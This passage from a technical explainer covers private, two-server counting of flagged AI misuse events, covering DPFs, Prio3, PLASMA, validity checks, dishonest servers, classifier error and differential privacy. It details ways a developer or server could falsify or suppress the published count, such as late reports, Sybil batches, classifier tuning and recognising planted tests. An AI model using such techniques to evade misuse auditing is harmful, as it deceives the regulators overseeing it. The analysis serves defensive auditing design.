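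Researchers have recently found several ways around this. Damie and colleagues compare their design with two from 2025, one by Goel and colleagues and one by Krips and Pullonen-Raudvere. The table shows how key length grows with N, the number of possible strings. Each design also multiplies these numbers by other factors, so they are not sizes in bytes.

| Design | Dishonest servers it tolerates | Key grows with | 2^20 strings | 2^64 strings |
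|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-server tree | One of two | log N | 20 | 64 |
| Goel and colleagues | All but one | Square root of N | 1,024 | 4.3 billion |
| Krips and Pullonen-Raudvere | All but one | log N | 20 | 64 |
| Damie and colleagues | Fewer than half | Cube root of N | 102 | 2.6 million |

Goel and colleagues' scheme needs only a pseudorandom generator, the same mild assumption as the two-server tree. But its key length includes the cube of the seed length, about two million for 128-bit seeds. Damie and colleagues calculate that the keys are longer than shares of the whole vector would be, and call the scheme impractical.

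The design by Krips and Pullonen-Raudvere has short keys and tolerates dishonesty by all but one of the servers, and a misuse count would need both. It relies on two new assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and cryptographers don't yet know how large its parameters must be for it to be secure. A regulator shouldn't use it for sensitive reports until cryptographers have studied it for longer.

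Damie and colleagues use an established assumption, decisional Diffie–Hellman, and get keys up to ten times shorter than those of earlier practical designs. But their scheme needs an honest majority. With three servers, it tolerates one dishonest server, like the two-server tree, and any two of the three might be able to open the reports. There are three such pairs, so adding the third server could make collusion easier. With five servers, the scheme would tolerate two dishonest ones, but someone would have to find five operators.

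The keys are also still too long for a detailed watch list. For 64-bit codes, the design needs two group elements for each of 2.6 million columns. At 32 bytes each, these elements alone would take about 170 MB per report, compared with about one kilobyte for a two-server key.

A regulator that is worried about collusion can use Prio3 and add a third server if its list of categories is short and public. If the list is long or secret, the regulator can use a DPF but has to rely on two servers.

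A cheaper way to involve a third organisation is to send reports through a proxy that removes internet addresses and other identifying details before the leader sees them. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest this, and Apple and Google did something similar in the COVID-19 system. Two colluding servers could still recover every category, but they would need the proxy's help to learn which client sent which report. The proxy works with DPFs, but it protects clients much less if the code itself identifies someone or if only a handful of firms report.

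### Making collusion costly

Most papers on two-server systems assume that the servers won't collude, and give short reasons. *P²RAG* (2026), for example, quotes earlier work by Microsoft researchers, who suggest that the law, the cost or conflicting business interests may prevent collusion, and that attackers who break into different systems may have no way to coordinate. These reasons are plausible for two rival companies, but weaker for two agencies of one government or for one attacker who breaks into both servers.

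Some researchers try to change the servers' incentives instead. *Private Aggregate Queries to Untrusted Databases* (2024) describes work that treats collusion as a game and adds retaliation to make honesty each server's best strategy. *Silent Guardians* (2026) cites a similar scheme by Gong and colleagues that aims to make collusion economically irrational.

Incentives of this kind depend on how likely collusion is to be detected. Suppose an operator could gain $1 million by pooling shares and would lose a deposit if caught. With a 50% chance of detection, a deposit of just over $2 million is enough to deter the operator. With a 1% chance, the deposit has to exceed $100 million, which few non-profits could afford.

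*Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019) shows how detection can work when several parties hold shares of a secret key. Anyone who produces the complete key has evidence of collusion, because others can check the key against public values. A party can then lose its deposit. A misuse report has no public value to check against, so someone who says that a report was in category 5 may have pooled the shares or guessed.

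A DPF could make a similar test possible, although nobody is known to have tried it. A tester could submit reports containing long random codes and keep the codes secret. If an employee of one of the servers later produced such a code, it would be strong evidence that the operators had pooled their shares, and the employee could claim a reward. Researchers have used a similar method to catch dishonest AI providers, by planting fake secrets in prompts. The tester would have to be trustworthy, because it could frame the operators by leaking a code. The test would also miss operators who pooled their shares and told nobody.

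*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) proposes a different incentive for two cloud companies that a customer hires to do the same calculation. The first company to report collusion escapes punishment and receives compensation, so neither can rely on the other's silence. But that scheme deals with companies that agree on a wrong answer, which a third party can detect by repeating the calculation. Servers that pool their shares can still publish the right answer, so repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal that they colluded.

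Fines and rewards also have no effect on a court order, and little on a government agency that believes it has good reasons to look.

Dauterman and colleagues propose auditing the servers' software instead. Secure hardware in the outside servers would prove which program each one runs, and a public log that nobody can edit would record every change. A client could then check that both servers run the published program, which doesn't pool shares. They recommend different types of hardware for different servers, so that one flaw doesn't expose them all. A developer could still hide a back door in an update, so the researchers suggest giving up the ability to send updates for highly sensitive applications, although the developer then couldn't fix security bugs.

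## Would the published count be true?

The published count can be wrong even if every report stays secret. A client might send a malformed report or a well-formed but false one, and a server might change the total. Some misuse is never reported because the classifier misses it or the client doesn't send the report. The draft standards protect the count only against malformed reports.

### How one bad key can ruin a histogram

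The simple DPF protocol adds up whatever the clients' keys expand to. An honest client's pair of keys expands to a single 1 among zeros, but a dishonest client could make a pair that adds 50,000 to the fraud total or fills every category with random numbers. Boneh and colleagues point out that a single client can corrupt the whole histogram this way. In their homepage example, such a client could make the malware problem seem to disappear.

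The servers therefore need to check each report before they count it. Neither server can see whether the vector is valid, because shares of a valid vector and an invalid one look alike. But each server can multiply its shares by known numbers and add them up, which is enough for the following test:

1. The servers agree on a random weight for each category and keep the weights secret from the clients.
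2. Each server multiplies its share for every category by that category's weight and adds up the results. The two servers' sums are shares of a number z.
3. They repeat this with the squares of the weights, which gives them shares of a second number, z*.
4. They accept the report if z² = z*.

Suppose there are four categories, with weights 7, 2, 9 and 4:

| Client's vector | z | z² | z* | Result |
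|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 9 | 81 | 81 | Accept |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 (two votes) | 16 | 256 | 130 | Reject |
| 0, 0, 5, 0 (five votes in one category) | 45 | 2,025 | 405 | Reject |

Real weights are large random numbers modulo a prime, and an invalid vector passes with a probability of about 2 divided by that prime, or about one in nine quintillion for a 64-bit prime. A vector of zeros also passes, which is useful because most reports won't match any string on a watch list.

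The servers must not reveal z. In the first row, z is 9, the weight of the third category, so anyone who knew the weights could tell which category the client reported. The client therefore also sends shares of random numbers, which the servers use to mask z and z*. They can then calculate z² − z* from the masked values. The result is 0 for every valid report, so it reveals nothing about the category.

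A dishonest server could still try to learn a report's category by tampering with the check. Suppose it guesses the third category and subtracts 18, twice that category's weight, from its share of z. If the guess is right, z changes from 9 to −9, its square is still 81, and the report passes. If the report is in the first category, z changes from 7 to −11, its square is 121 instead of 49, and the report fails. The server could tell whether its guess was right by seeing whether the report passed.

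To prevent this, Boneh and colleagues have the client share a second copy of the vector, multiplied by a secret random number κ. The servers calculate z** from this copy with the original weights, and check that

(z² − z*) + (κz − z**) = 0.

If a server changes z by Δ, the second bracket changes by κΔ. The server doesn't know κ, so it can't cancel this change, and the report almost certainly fails whatever its category.

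Prio3 must guard against a different attack. Some of the random numbers in its check depend on the client's own shares, so a dishonest client could privately try one set of shares after another until an invalid report passed. Barnes and colleagues explain that this search takes too much computation when the numbers come from a larger range, which is why Prio3Histogram uses 16 bytes per number instead of eight.

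The servers must also keep the key used for their random checks secret from clients, because a client that knew it could design an invalid report that passed. A developer that ran one server and also submitted reports would have this key, which is another reason for developers to act only as clients.

### Voting for several strings at once

The check covers only the strings that the servers look up, so a client may be able to cheat if the watch list is secret. Suppose a regulator is watching for a single jailbreak, and a client wants to inflate that jailbreak's count without knowing which one it is. The client could send keys that expand to a 1 at every string. The servers would evaluate them at one string, find a single 1 and accept the report. With a longer list, the servers would catch a client that voted for several strings only if at least two of those strings were on the list.

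Boneh and colleagues stop this double voting with "extractable" DPFs. The servers first check that both keys contain the same correction words, for example by exchanging a hash. If the correction words match and the output numbers are large enough, a client can't feasibly find keys that give a 1 at two strings it has chosen. At all but one string, its keys give either 0 or a random-looking number, and a random-looking number fails the check on the outputs if its string is on the list.

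The proof treats the pseudorandom generator as a truly random function. If the seeds have λ bits, the strings have n bits and the client runs the generator t times, the client's chance of success is at most (4t² + 2nt + 1)/2^λ. With 128-bit seeds and 2^50 runs, about a quadrillion, this bound is roughly 1 in 67 million.

This protection needs outputs of at least 128 bits, so the 64-bit counts in the earlier table of key sizes are too small. Poplar1 uses 255-bit numbers for complete strings but 64-bit numbers higher up the tree, so its intermediate counts have weaker protection. For a million codes, 255-bit outputs would lengthen the key from 349 to 373 bytes, and the material for the check would add about 96 bytes more.

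Another way to check a client's keys is verifiable function secret sharing. *Lightweight, Verifiable Function Secret Sharing and its Applications* (de Castro and Polychroniadou, 2021) presents a version designed to need only fast, symmetric-key operations. As in Mastic, the servers compare short proof strings, which take 256 bits if the seeds are 128 bits long.

### A valid report can be false

None of these checks can show that an event happened. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a survey of people's heights that accepts values from 80 to 250 cm. A client can't report a height of 400 cm, but it can report any number of false heights within the range. Similarly, a developer embarrassed by its fraud figures could report 27,000 fraud events as spam, and the servers would accept all of them.

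Fake reports do the most damage in small categories. A hundred would increase the fraud count from 67,000 to 67,100, but the biological weapon count from 12 to 112. A rival or a prankster could cause public alarm with very little effort. (Fake reports can also help someone isolate a real one, which is a threat to privacy as well as to accuracy.)

The usual defences are to authenticate clients and limit how many reports each can send. The helper receives reports only through the leader, so Geoghegan and colleagues suggest including in each report a token that both servers can check. This would work well if the clients were a few dozen registered firms, but it would be much harder with software that people use without logging in.

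Rate limits are less useful against a large developer. A firm that legitimately sends a million reports a month could easily add a hundred false ones. The problem is worse when firms send monthly sums, because the range check then has to allow large numbers. If the limit is a million events per category, one firm can add a million false events with a single report that passes the check.

A TEE can make reports harder to falsify, since it proves which program assigned the categories. Barnes and colleagues say that if clients' software runs in TEEs, it may be reasonable to assume that no client is malicious and to omit the validity checks. But the operator could still have its staff type fake requests into the chatbot, or stop real reports from being sent.

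Clients can also cheat with the noise if they add their own for privacy, as the phones in the COVID-19 system did. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), which describes a system for private statistics, notes that a corrupt client could change or omit its noise. This would distort the result but would not expose anyone else's data.

### A server that changes the total

Suppose the true fraud total is 67,000 and one server subtracts 30,000 from its sum before sending it to the collector. The collector adds the two servers' sums and gets 37,000. Each sum looks random on its own, so the collector sees nothing wrong. Barnes and colleagues confirm that a server can do this undetected.

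The method therefore needs only one honest server to keep the reports private, but two honest servers to get the count right.

A server that lowers a total without knowing its true value takes a risk. If it subtracts 20 from a total of 12, the result is −8, which modular arithmetic turns into an enormous number. A developer that also sent the reports would know its own totals and could avoid this mistake. If one server is also the collector, it can wait for the other server's sum and then publish any total it likes.

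Servers can also leave reports out. The leader can fail to pass one on, and either server can make a valid report fail the check. They can't see the categories, so they can't pick out fraud reports to remove. But the leader knows who sent each report, so it could discard one firm's reports. Before the helper releases its sum, it computes a count of the reports it has added up and a checksum of their IDs. This should reveal whether the two servers counted different reports, but not whether the leader withheld a report from the start. Boneh and colleagues suggest that an honest server could stop the count if too many reports fail.

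Poplar doesn't try to prevent a dishonest server from changing its output. Its design assumes that the servers belong to organisations that gain nothing from a wrong answer, though they might gain from seeing private data. That assumption is plausible for a browser maker that wants to fix crashes, but less so for a developer counting misuse of its own AI models, since a lower count makes it look safer. A regulator might have the opposite incentive if a higher count helped it get a larger budget.

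### Comparing three totals

A third server can help detect a server that changes the total. *PLASMA* (Mouris, Sarkar and Tsoutsos) gives advertising as an example where one company might benefit from inflated figures. In the basic version of the system, each client makes three pairs of DPF keys for the same string, one for each pair of servers. Each pair of servers then produces its own histogram. If at most one server is dishonest, at least one of the three histograms comes from two honest servers.

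Suppose the true count for malware is 465 and server C subtracts 35 in each of its sessions. Servers A and B get 465, but both pairs that include C get 430, so a majority vote would choose the false count. The honest servers can't choose the odd one out either, because they would see the same three totals if the true count were 430 and A had added 35 in its session with B. PLASMA's servers therefore stop when the totals disagree.

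The public would then know that something had gone wrong, but it would have no count and might not know whom to blame. A developer that ran one of the servers could use this to suppress a bad month's figures.

PLASMA is practical to run. For a million clients with 256-bit strings and a 1% threshold, it took about five minutes and cost less than a dollar. It was five to ten times as fast as Poplar. It checks clients' reports in one batch, using a tree of hashes. If every report is well formed, the servers exchange only one pair of hashes. If some reports are malformed, the servers find them by following mismatched hashes down the tree.

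Any two of PLASMA's three servers can together read the reports, because each pair holds both keys for one session. The regulator would get better protection against a false total but probably weaker privacy. An October 2023 draft of Mastic by Mouris and colleagues also describes a three-server mode to withstand a dishonest server, but DAP supports only two servers.

### Proving the total with two servers

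The servers could instead prove that they added correctly. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) describes how two or more servers can publish a histogram with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof also covers the noise the servers add for privacy. Otherwise, a dishonest server could change a small category's count from 12 to 2 and attribute the difference to noise. The method can be combined with Prio and Poplar, so it suits a regulator that has found only two operators better than PLASMA does.

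A simpler kind of proof uses commitments. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it, and some kinds let anyone combine commitments to several numbers into a commitment to their sum. If three firms commit to 120, 45 and 300, the result is a commitment to 465, and a server that published 430 would fail the check. *NFSA* (2026) suggests this for a system with one server, but says that making the whole system verifiable remains a challenge. Commitments would suit sixteen monthly totals per firm, but with a million codes, committing to every entry would make the reports long again, and the DPF would lose its main advantage.

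The basic version of verifiable function secret sharing checks only that the client made its keys properly, so a server can accept good keys and still report a false sum. *Publicly Verifiable Private Information Retrieval Protocols Based on Function Secret Sharing* (Zhu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets any third party check the servers' answers. That method is for database queries, where one user creates the keys and publishes a matching verification key. It would need substantial changes to work for a misuse total, which combines keys from as many as a million reports.

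Trusted hardware can also limit what a dishonest server does. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a small protected module that sits next to the graphics processor in each of two servers. The rest of each machine is untrusted. The module attaches three secret authentication tags to each value and releases a result only after checking them. Over four billion batches of checks, the chance that an altered value passes is about 1 in 2^148.

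Attestation alone wouldn't provide this protection. Xue and colleagues point out that it proves which program runs inside the module, but not that the untrusted processor outside calculated correctly. Computation in their design takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as in a version that trusts the servers, according to a performance model.

The design is for private AI inference and database lookups, not counting. In a misuse count, a party could still supply false inputs or refuse to run the program. The design also requires trust in the chip. In a database lookup, both modules learn which entry the user wants, so in a misuse count they might well learn each report's category. A regulator that trusted the modules that much could do the whole count inside one of them.

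### What the classifier gets wrong

Even a perfect sum of honest reports counts flags rather than misuse, and the two can be very different. Suppose that 0.01% of the one billion monthly conversations in the worked example involve misuse, and that the classifiers detect 90% of it and wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent conversations. (These rates are invented.)

- There are 100,000 conversations with misuse. The classifiers flag 90,000 and miss 10,000.
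- There are 999,900,000 innocent conversations. The classifiers flag 999,900 of them.
- The histogram shows 1,089,900 flagged events, of which about 8% are real.

The classifiers rarely flag innocent conversations, but there are so many innocent conversations that false alarms outnumber real cases by eleven to one. Rare categories are even more sensitive to false alarms. A biological weapon classifier with only one false alarm per 100 million conversations would produce ten a month, which could account for ten of the twelve events in that category.

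A developer can also change the count by making its classifiers stricter or looser about what they flag. In this table, the amount of misuse is always 100,000:

| Setting | Misuse detected | False-alarm rate | Flagged events | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only clear cases | 70% | 0.01% | 169,990 | 41% |
| Original setting | 90% | 0.1% | 1,089,900 | 8% |
| Flags anything doubtful | 97% | 0.5% | 5,096,500 | 2% |

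The published count varies thirtyfold with no change in how people use the model. Yet if misuse doubled to 200,000 at the original setting, the count would rise by only about 8%, to 1,179,800. It would rise slightly more if the false-alarm rate went from 0.1% to 0.11%. A regulator that saw an 8% increase couldn't tell whether misuse had doubled or the false-alarm rate had risen slightly.

If the error rates are known, it is possible to correct the count. Let q be the share of conversations that the classifiers flag, s the share of misuse they detect, f the false-alarm rate and m the true share of misuse. Then q = ms + (1 − m)f, which gives:

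m = (q − f)/(s − f).

With the original figures, this gives exactly 0.01%, or 100,000 conversations. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the auditor estimates f at 0.105% instead of 0.1%, the formula gives about 44,000, and at 0.11% the result is negative. An auditor would need about 1.5 million innocent conversations that resembled real traffic to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 5% of its value.

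The histogram also leaves out flagged events that never reached the servers and conversations that no classifier examined. Under DAP, once the servers have released a batch, they reject any further reports for it, so a developer could lower its March count by sending some reports too late. The regulator should ask for the number of conversations screened and the number of late or rejected reports, as well as the histogram.

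### Checking the developer

The remaining checks have to take place at the developer. No one is known to have tried them on a private misuse count, so the examples below are only illustrations.

**Signed logs** would make it harder for a developer to change its records later. Each day, the developer could arrange its log of flagged events in a tree of hashes and publish a signature on the top hash. If it later altered any entry, the top hash would no longer match the signed one. About 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry was in a log of a million events.

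An auditor could then choose log entries at random and ask the servers whether they had counted the matching reports. The servers already keep lists of IDs to catch duplicates, so they could answer without revealing any categories. If the developer had failed to report 5% of its flagged events, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If it had left out only the 12 biological weapon events, the auditor would almost certainly need to check that category separately. A signed log also can't reveal an event that the developer never recorded.

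Planted test events can catch some of these omissions. The regulator could send 1,000 requests that it knows should be flagged, from ordinary-looking accounts, and see how many reach the final count. This tests the classifier, the developer's reporting and the servers together. In a large category, the planted events would be hard to detect, because chance could move a count of 67,000 by a few hundred from month to month.

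With a DPF, the regulator could count its test prompts separately if each report contained a hash of the prompt. It would put the hashes of its test prompts on the secret watch list, and a count of 900 would mean that 90% of them had been counted. The developer must not run either server, because both servers need the list. Even then, a dishonest server could leave these counts unchanged and alter only the fraud total, so planted events don't replace a proof of the sum.

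The developer might also learn to recognise the tests, just as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleaner during them. Planted prompts also measure only how well the classifier detects misuse the regulator has thought of, which is probably easier to detect than a new jailbreak.

Auditing flagged events is the best way to deal with false alarms. If reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations in the example, they would find about 83 real cases. The regulator could then estimate, with 95% confidence, that the histogram contained between about 71,000 and 109,000 real cases. This estimate is much more reliable than one from the correction formula and doesn't require an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

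Random sampling is a poor way to estimate the rate of missed misuse. Only about one in 100,000 unflagged conversations contains misuse, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 private conversations, on average, to find one case. Planted events are a better way to estimate the rate, despite their weaknesses.

When a developer changes its classifier, it could run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a month and publish both counts. If the old version flagged 170,000 conversations and the new one flagged 1.09 million, the regulator would know that the increase came from the classifier.

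These audits are easiest when the developer can read the prompts, which is also when the two servers add the least privacy. If the classifier runs in a TEE and nobody can read the flagged conversations, reviewers cannot check a sample of them. A larger model inside the TEE could re-examine a random sample and report only how often it agreed with the classifier. Someone would still have to check the larger model, perhaps using conversations that users agreed to share.

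## What can the published histogram reveal about a person?

The published histogram can expose someone even when its counts are exactly right and both servers are honest. Secret sharing hides the individual reports but not the totals, and a total can be specific enough to describe one person.

Suppose a regulator gets a separate histogram for each country, and Iceland's shows one event in the biological weapon category. The histogram contains no names, but Iceland has few laboratories, and someone who knows a microbiologist there who uses the chatbot for work could reasonably guess that the event came from that person. The microbiologist may well be innocent, since most events in such a rare category could be false alarms.

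Larger counts can expose people too. If a firm's histogram for a month has 40 flagged events under malware and zero in the other fifteen categories, anyone who knows that a particular employee had a flagged event that month also learns that it concerned malware.

### Subtracting one table from another

Two harmless tables can become revealing when they overlap. Suppose a trade association publishes totals for fifty firms, and a regulator publishes totals for the same month for the forty-nine of them that are based in the EU:

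| | Malware | Fraud | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 firms | 4,210 | 9,875 | 12 |
| The 49 EU firms | 4,207 | 9,871 | 11 |
| Difference | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The bottom row is the fiftieth firm's own table. If that firm is a two-person consultancy, the row describes two people.

DAP prevents this within a single measurement task. The servers sort reports into buckets, such as one for each hour, and Geoghegan and colleagues require them to refuse any request that includes a bucket they have already released. A collector therefore can't ask for all of March and then for March without its last day. But the rule doesn't help if the firms report separately to two tasks, or if a developer also publishes its own table. In those cases, the organisations would have to coordinate what they publish.

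### Isolating a single report

Fake reports can distort the count and also expose a real report. Submitting many fake reports while posing as many clients is called a Sybil attack.

Suppose the servers release a batch only if it has at least 1,000 reports, and the leader wants to know what one person's report contains. The leader lets that report through, holds back everyone else's and adds 999 fake reports in the spam category. If the published histogram shows 999 events for spam and 1 for malware, the person's event was about malware. This attack works even if the helper follows the protocol and the servers don't collude.

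Geoghegan and colleagues warn that DAP is especially vulnerable when the leader carries out the attack. An outsider can't hold back other people's reports, but can still subtract the fake ones from the total, so that each real report is hidden among fewer others.

The leader may not need fake reports. DAP has two ways of forming a batch, and in one of them the leader chooses the reports almost freely. If a bank has sent 1,000 reports, the leader can put exactly those into one batch, and the published histogram will then show only that bank's counts. The other way defines a batch by a time interval, which gives the leader less freedom, though a quiet hour might contain reports from only one or two clients.

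Where clients authenticate themselves, both servers can also check that a batch includes enough different clients.

Some systems deliberately let the recipient choose the batch. *On the Differential Privacy and Interactivity of Privacy Sandbox Reports* (2024) analyses one that measures advertising in web browsers. Advertising companies hold the encrypted reports, filter them by details they can read, and send any they choose to an aggregation service inside a TEE. The service adds random noise to the totals before returning them, so a report's privacy doesn't depend on the companies choosing a sensible batch.

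### Why a minimum batch size isn't enough

Both servers check the minimum batch size, so a dishonest leader can't waive it alone. Geoghegan and colleagues recommend no particular minimum, because the right one depends on the application, but they advise servers to refuse tasks whose minimum is too small.

A larger minimum wouldn't solve the problems above, because it applies to the whole batch, not to each category. The worked example has a million reports, but one category has only 12. A thousand reports from one bank, or a thousand fake ones, also count toward the minimum just as reports from a thousand people would.

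Withholding any category with fewer than, say, 20 events may not hide its count. DAP gives the collector the exact number of reports in the batch. If each report contains one event, and the collector publishes that number along with the fifteen larger totals, anyone can find the missing total by subtraction: 1,000,000 − 999,988 = 12. The collector would have to withhold a second category as well, and readers would still know the sum of the two. Withholding small counts also removes the category that a regulator would most want to see.

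### When sending a report gives someone away

Uploads can reveal information that the histogram doesn't. If only flagged users send uploads, an upload shows that its sender was flagged, even if its contents are encrypted. Classifiers on users' devices have the same problem.

Spain's official COVID-19 app, Radar COVID, had this fault in 2020. According to *CVE-2020-26230* in the US National Vulnerability Database, the app uploaded data only for users who had tested positive. A mobile network, an internet provider or the operator of a hotel's Wi-Fi could therefore identify people with the virus by watching for the upload. The developers fixed this by making every user's app send dummy traffic. Klingbeil, an architect of Germany's Corona-Warn-App, described a similar defence, in which the app simulated realistic communication with its server.

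Radar COVID's developers first drew the times for dummy traffic from a uniform distribution and later switched to an exponential one. With exponential waiting times, the time since the last upload does not help predict when the next will occur.

In a misuse count, a real report should also replace a scheduled "nothing flagged" report. If every device reports at noon, an extra upload at 10:14 is easy to recognize as a real report.

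Firms that want to hide their monthly totals could pad their uploads to a fixed number or add a random number of dummies. The histogram system in *Nebula* (2024), which has a single aggregation server, uses random dummies to obscure how many clients share a rare value. Because dummies can only raise a count, the system draws their number from a version of the Laplace distribution (described below) that never goes below zero.

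An anonymising proxy, like the one in the COVID-19 statistics system, can hide the sender from the leader. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest using the Oblivious HTTP standard for this. The proxy would also have to take over checking that clients are genuine.

A proxy doesn't replace dummy reports. If only flagged users send anything, the proxy learns who they are, and so does anyone watching the network between them and the proxy. The report may also contain clues that the proxy can't remove, such as the time the client made it. Rounding that time to the nearest day would help.

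### A device that someone later inspects

A device that reports once a month has to store its count between reports, when an employer, a border officer or the next user of a library computer might look at it. *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (Feldman, McMillan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to protect the count from such an intruder.

Their solution is to store the count in encrypted form on a device that can't decrypt it. The device has a public key, which can only encrypt, while the server has the matching private key. To record whether a device had at least one flagged event during the month, the method works roughly as follows:

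1. At the start of the month, the device stores an encrypted 0.
2. Every hour, if nothing has happened, the device "rerandomises" the stored value, which turns it into a different-looking encryption of the same number.
3. If there has been a flagged event, the device replaces the stored value with an encrypted 1.
4. At the end of the month, the device sends the encrypted value to the server, sometimes substituting a random bit as noise.

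An intruder who inspects the device every hour sees a different stored value each time, and can't tell which change recorded an event. To count several events, the device keeps a row of encrypted flags for "none", "one", "two" and so on. The flag for the current count is 1 and the rest are 0, and each event moves the 1 to the next flag.

In the two-server version, the device stores two secret shares, each encrypted for a different server, along with encrypted proofs that the shares are valid. The proofs stay valid when the device rerandomises the encryption. The basic version resists an intruder who works with neither server. With encryption that allows addition, the method can also resist an intruder who works with one of them.

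Feldman and colleagues prove that protecting a device's count with noise alone, instead of encryption, would make the final total much less accurate. If the device updates its count T times, the error in the total grows by a factor of about √T. With hourly updates over 30 days, T is 720 and the error is about 27 times larger. Their encrypted method avoids this added error.

No one is known to have used local pan-privacy to count AI misuse. It would make sense only on a device that doesn't keep its chat history, since an intruder could otherwise read the prompts themselves.

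### A limit on what any result can reveal

None of these measures makes an exact total safe, because someone may know nearly all the other reports. Differential privacy deals with this by making the total slightly random, so that one contribution makes little difference to what the public sees.

The definition compares two "neighbouring" batches, D and D′, which differ in one contribution. Let M be the procedure that turns a batch into a published histogram. M is ε-differentially private (ε is epsilon) if, for every pair of neighbouring batches and every set S of possible results,

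Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing the contribution therefore changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1, this factor is about 2.7, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a person had a flagged event could be at most 73% sure after seeing the histogram. At ε = 8, they could become 99.97% sure.

Adding Laplace noise to each count meets the definition. The noise is a random whole number, positive or negative, and its probability falls by the same factor with each step away from zero. Suppose the published count is 14. If the true count is 12, the noise was 2, and if the true count is 11, the noise was 3. At epsilon 1, noise of 2 is about 2.7 times as likely as noise of 3, so a reader learns a little about which count is true, but no more than the definition allows.

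The limit holds no matter how much the reader knows. In the Sybil attack, a leader that knows 999 of the reports might see a malware count of 3 or −1 instead of 1, so it can't be confident that the last report was about malware. If two overlapping tables each have their own noise, the difference between them is noisy too. But each additional table about the same people weakens the protection, so an epsilon of 1 covers only one release.

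Noise on the counts can't hide whether someone sent a report. In *Differential Privacy Mechanisms for DAP*, Chen, McMillan and colleagues (2023) point out that DAP reveals the number of reports in a batch, so the batches that differential privacy compares must have the same number. They suggest comparing a batch with the same batch after one person's report is replaced by a fixed value, such as zero. In a misuse count, that value would be "nothing flagged". The guarantee therefore covers whether someone had a flagged event only if people without one also send reports.

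### Why each server adds its own noise

In the two-server design, each server adds enough noise to provide the whole privacy guarantee by itself. If only one server added noise, it could subtract that noise from the published total or secretly add none. Cook (2024) explains in *Combining Privacy Preserving Telemetry with Differential Privacy* that when both servers add noise this way, the result stays differentially private as long as one of them is honest. ISRG's Janus software has supported this for Prio3 histograms since 2024.

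The disadvantage is that two honest servers add more noise than necessary. The standard deviation, which measures how far noise typically moves a count, is about 1.4 times what it would be with one server's noise. *Simple and Efficient Binomial Protocols for Differential Privacy in MPC* (Case and Thomson, 2024) proposes a way to avoid this. As Cook describes it, the servers jointly flip many coins in secret-shared form and add up the results, so they add noise only once and neither server knows how much. This may require extra rounds of communication and a change to DAP.

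Splitting one dose of noise between the two servers would be riskier, because a dishonest server could leave out its half. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Infinitely Divisible Noise for Differential Privacy*, study how several parties can each add part of the noise. That approach suits systems with many clients, where a few missing parts make little difference.

Clients can also add noise before they split their reports, as phones did in the COVID-19 system. *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (McMillan, Javidbakht and colleagues, 2022) calculates that if each device adds enough noise for an epsilon of 3, the total of more than 1,000 devices has an epsilon of at most 1, with a failure allowance of one in a million. This depends on the other devices adding their noise. In a Sybil attack with 999 fake clients, the real client would have only its own epsilon of 3, which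 allows a factor of 20 instead of 2.7. The protection from noise added by an honest server doesn't depend on other clients.

Clients need some assurance that the servers will add the promised noise. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) Report Binding Extensions* (Thomson, 2025) proposes tying each report to the chosen privacy settings so that servers can't later process it under weaker ones.

### What happens to the count of 12

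In the worked example, suppose each person contributes at most one flagged event, people without one report "nothing flagged", and the servers publish counts only for the sixteen misuse categories. Removing one person's event then changes one published count by 1. At epsilon 1, the combined Laplace noise from the two servers has a standard deviation of about 2.

If the true count for biological weapons were 12, the published count would be between 8 and 16 about 97% of the time. A regulator could tell a true count of 12 from 0 or 30, but not from 13. The fraud count of 67,000 would be off by about the same amount, which is negligible for a count that large.

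This noise hides whether a person had a flagged event better than it hides the event's category. Moving an event from fraud to malware changes two counts, so the factor rises from 2.7 to about 7.4. Janus uses a stricter definition that covers such a change. Cook (2024) proves in *Differential Privacy Mechanism for Prio3 and PureDpDiscreteLaplace* that each server must add Laplace noise with twice the scale to meet that definition, which gives a combined standard deviation of about 4. The count of 12 would then be published as a number between 4 and 20 about 96% of the time, which is less accurate but still useful.

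The type of noise also matters. In the draft by Chen and colleagues, which expired in 2024, each server adds Gaussian noise. At an epsilon of 0.906, the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 12, compared with about 4.4 for Laplace noise under the same definition. With Gaussian noise, a published count of 12 could easily come from a category with no events.

Long lists of categories cause a different problem, because noise alone can give some unreported categories large counts. Suppose the regulator uses a DPF to count a million possible codes and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each count. About 30 codes that nobody reported would still show a count of 12 or more, and a real count of 12 would be hard to pick out among them. With a watch list of 1,000 strings, a false count of 12 or more would appear in only about one release in 35.

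### Fifty events from one person

The discussion so far assumes that each person produces only one event. But someone who rewords a forbidden request fifty times can produce fifty flagged events, so it matters whether the guarantee covers each event separately or all of a person's events together.

Event-level protection hides any single event. If a person made fifty requests, an epsilon of 1 per event guarantees only an epsilon of 50 for all of them together, which is no protection in practice. A reader might be unable to tell whether the person made any particular request, but could still find out that they had made dozens.

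User-level protection treats everything a person contributes as one unit. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the US standards institute's guidance on such choices. According to Captain Compliance's summary, *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, the guidance calls user-level protection the safest default and warns that event-level protection can be surprisingly weak for people with many records, such as someone who often buys lattes.

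User-level protection requires noise proportional to the maximum number of events one person could add. If that maximum is fifty, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 2 to 100, and the published count for biological weapons would be negative about 44% of the time. The fraud count would still be usable, since an error of 100 in 67,000 is 0.15%.

The usual remedy is to cap how many events each person can contribute. Barnes and colleagues regard some limit of this kind as necessary for differential privacy. The table shows the effect at epsilon 1 when the true count is 12:

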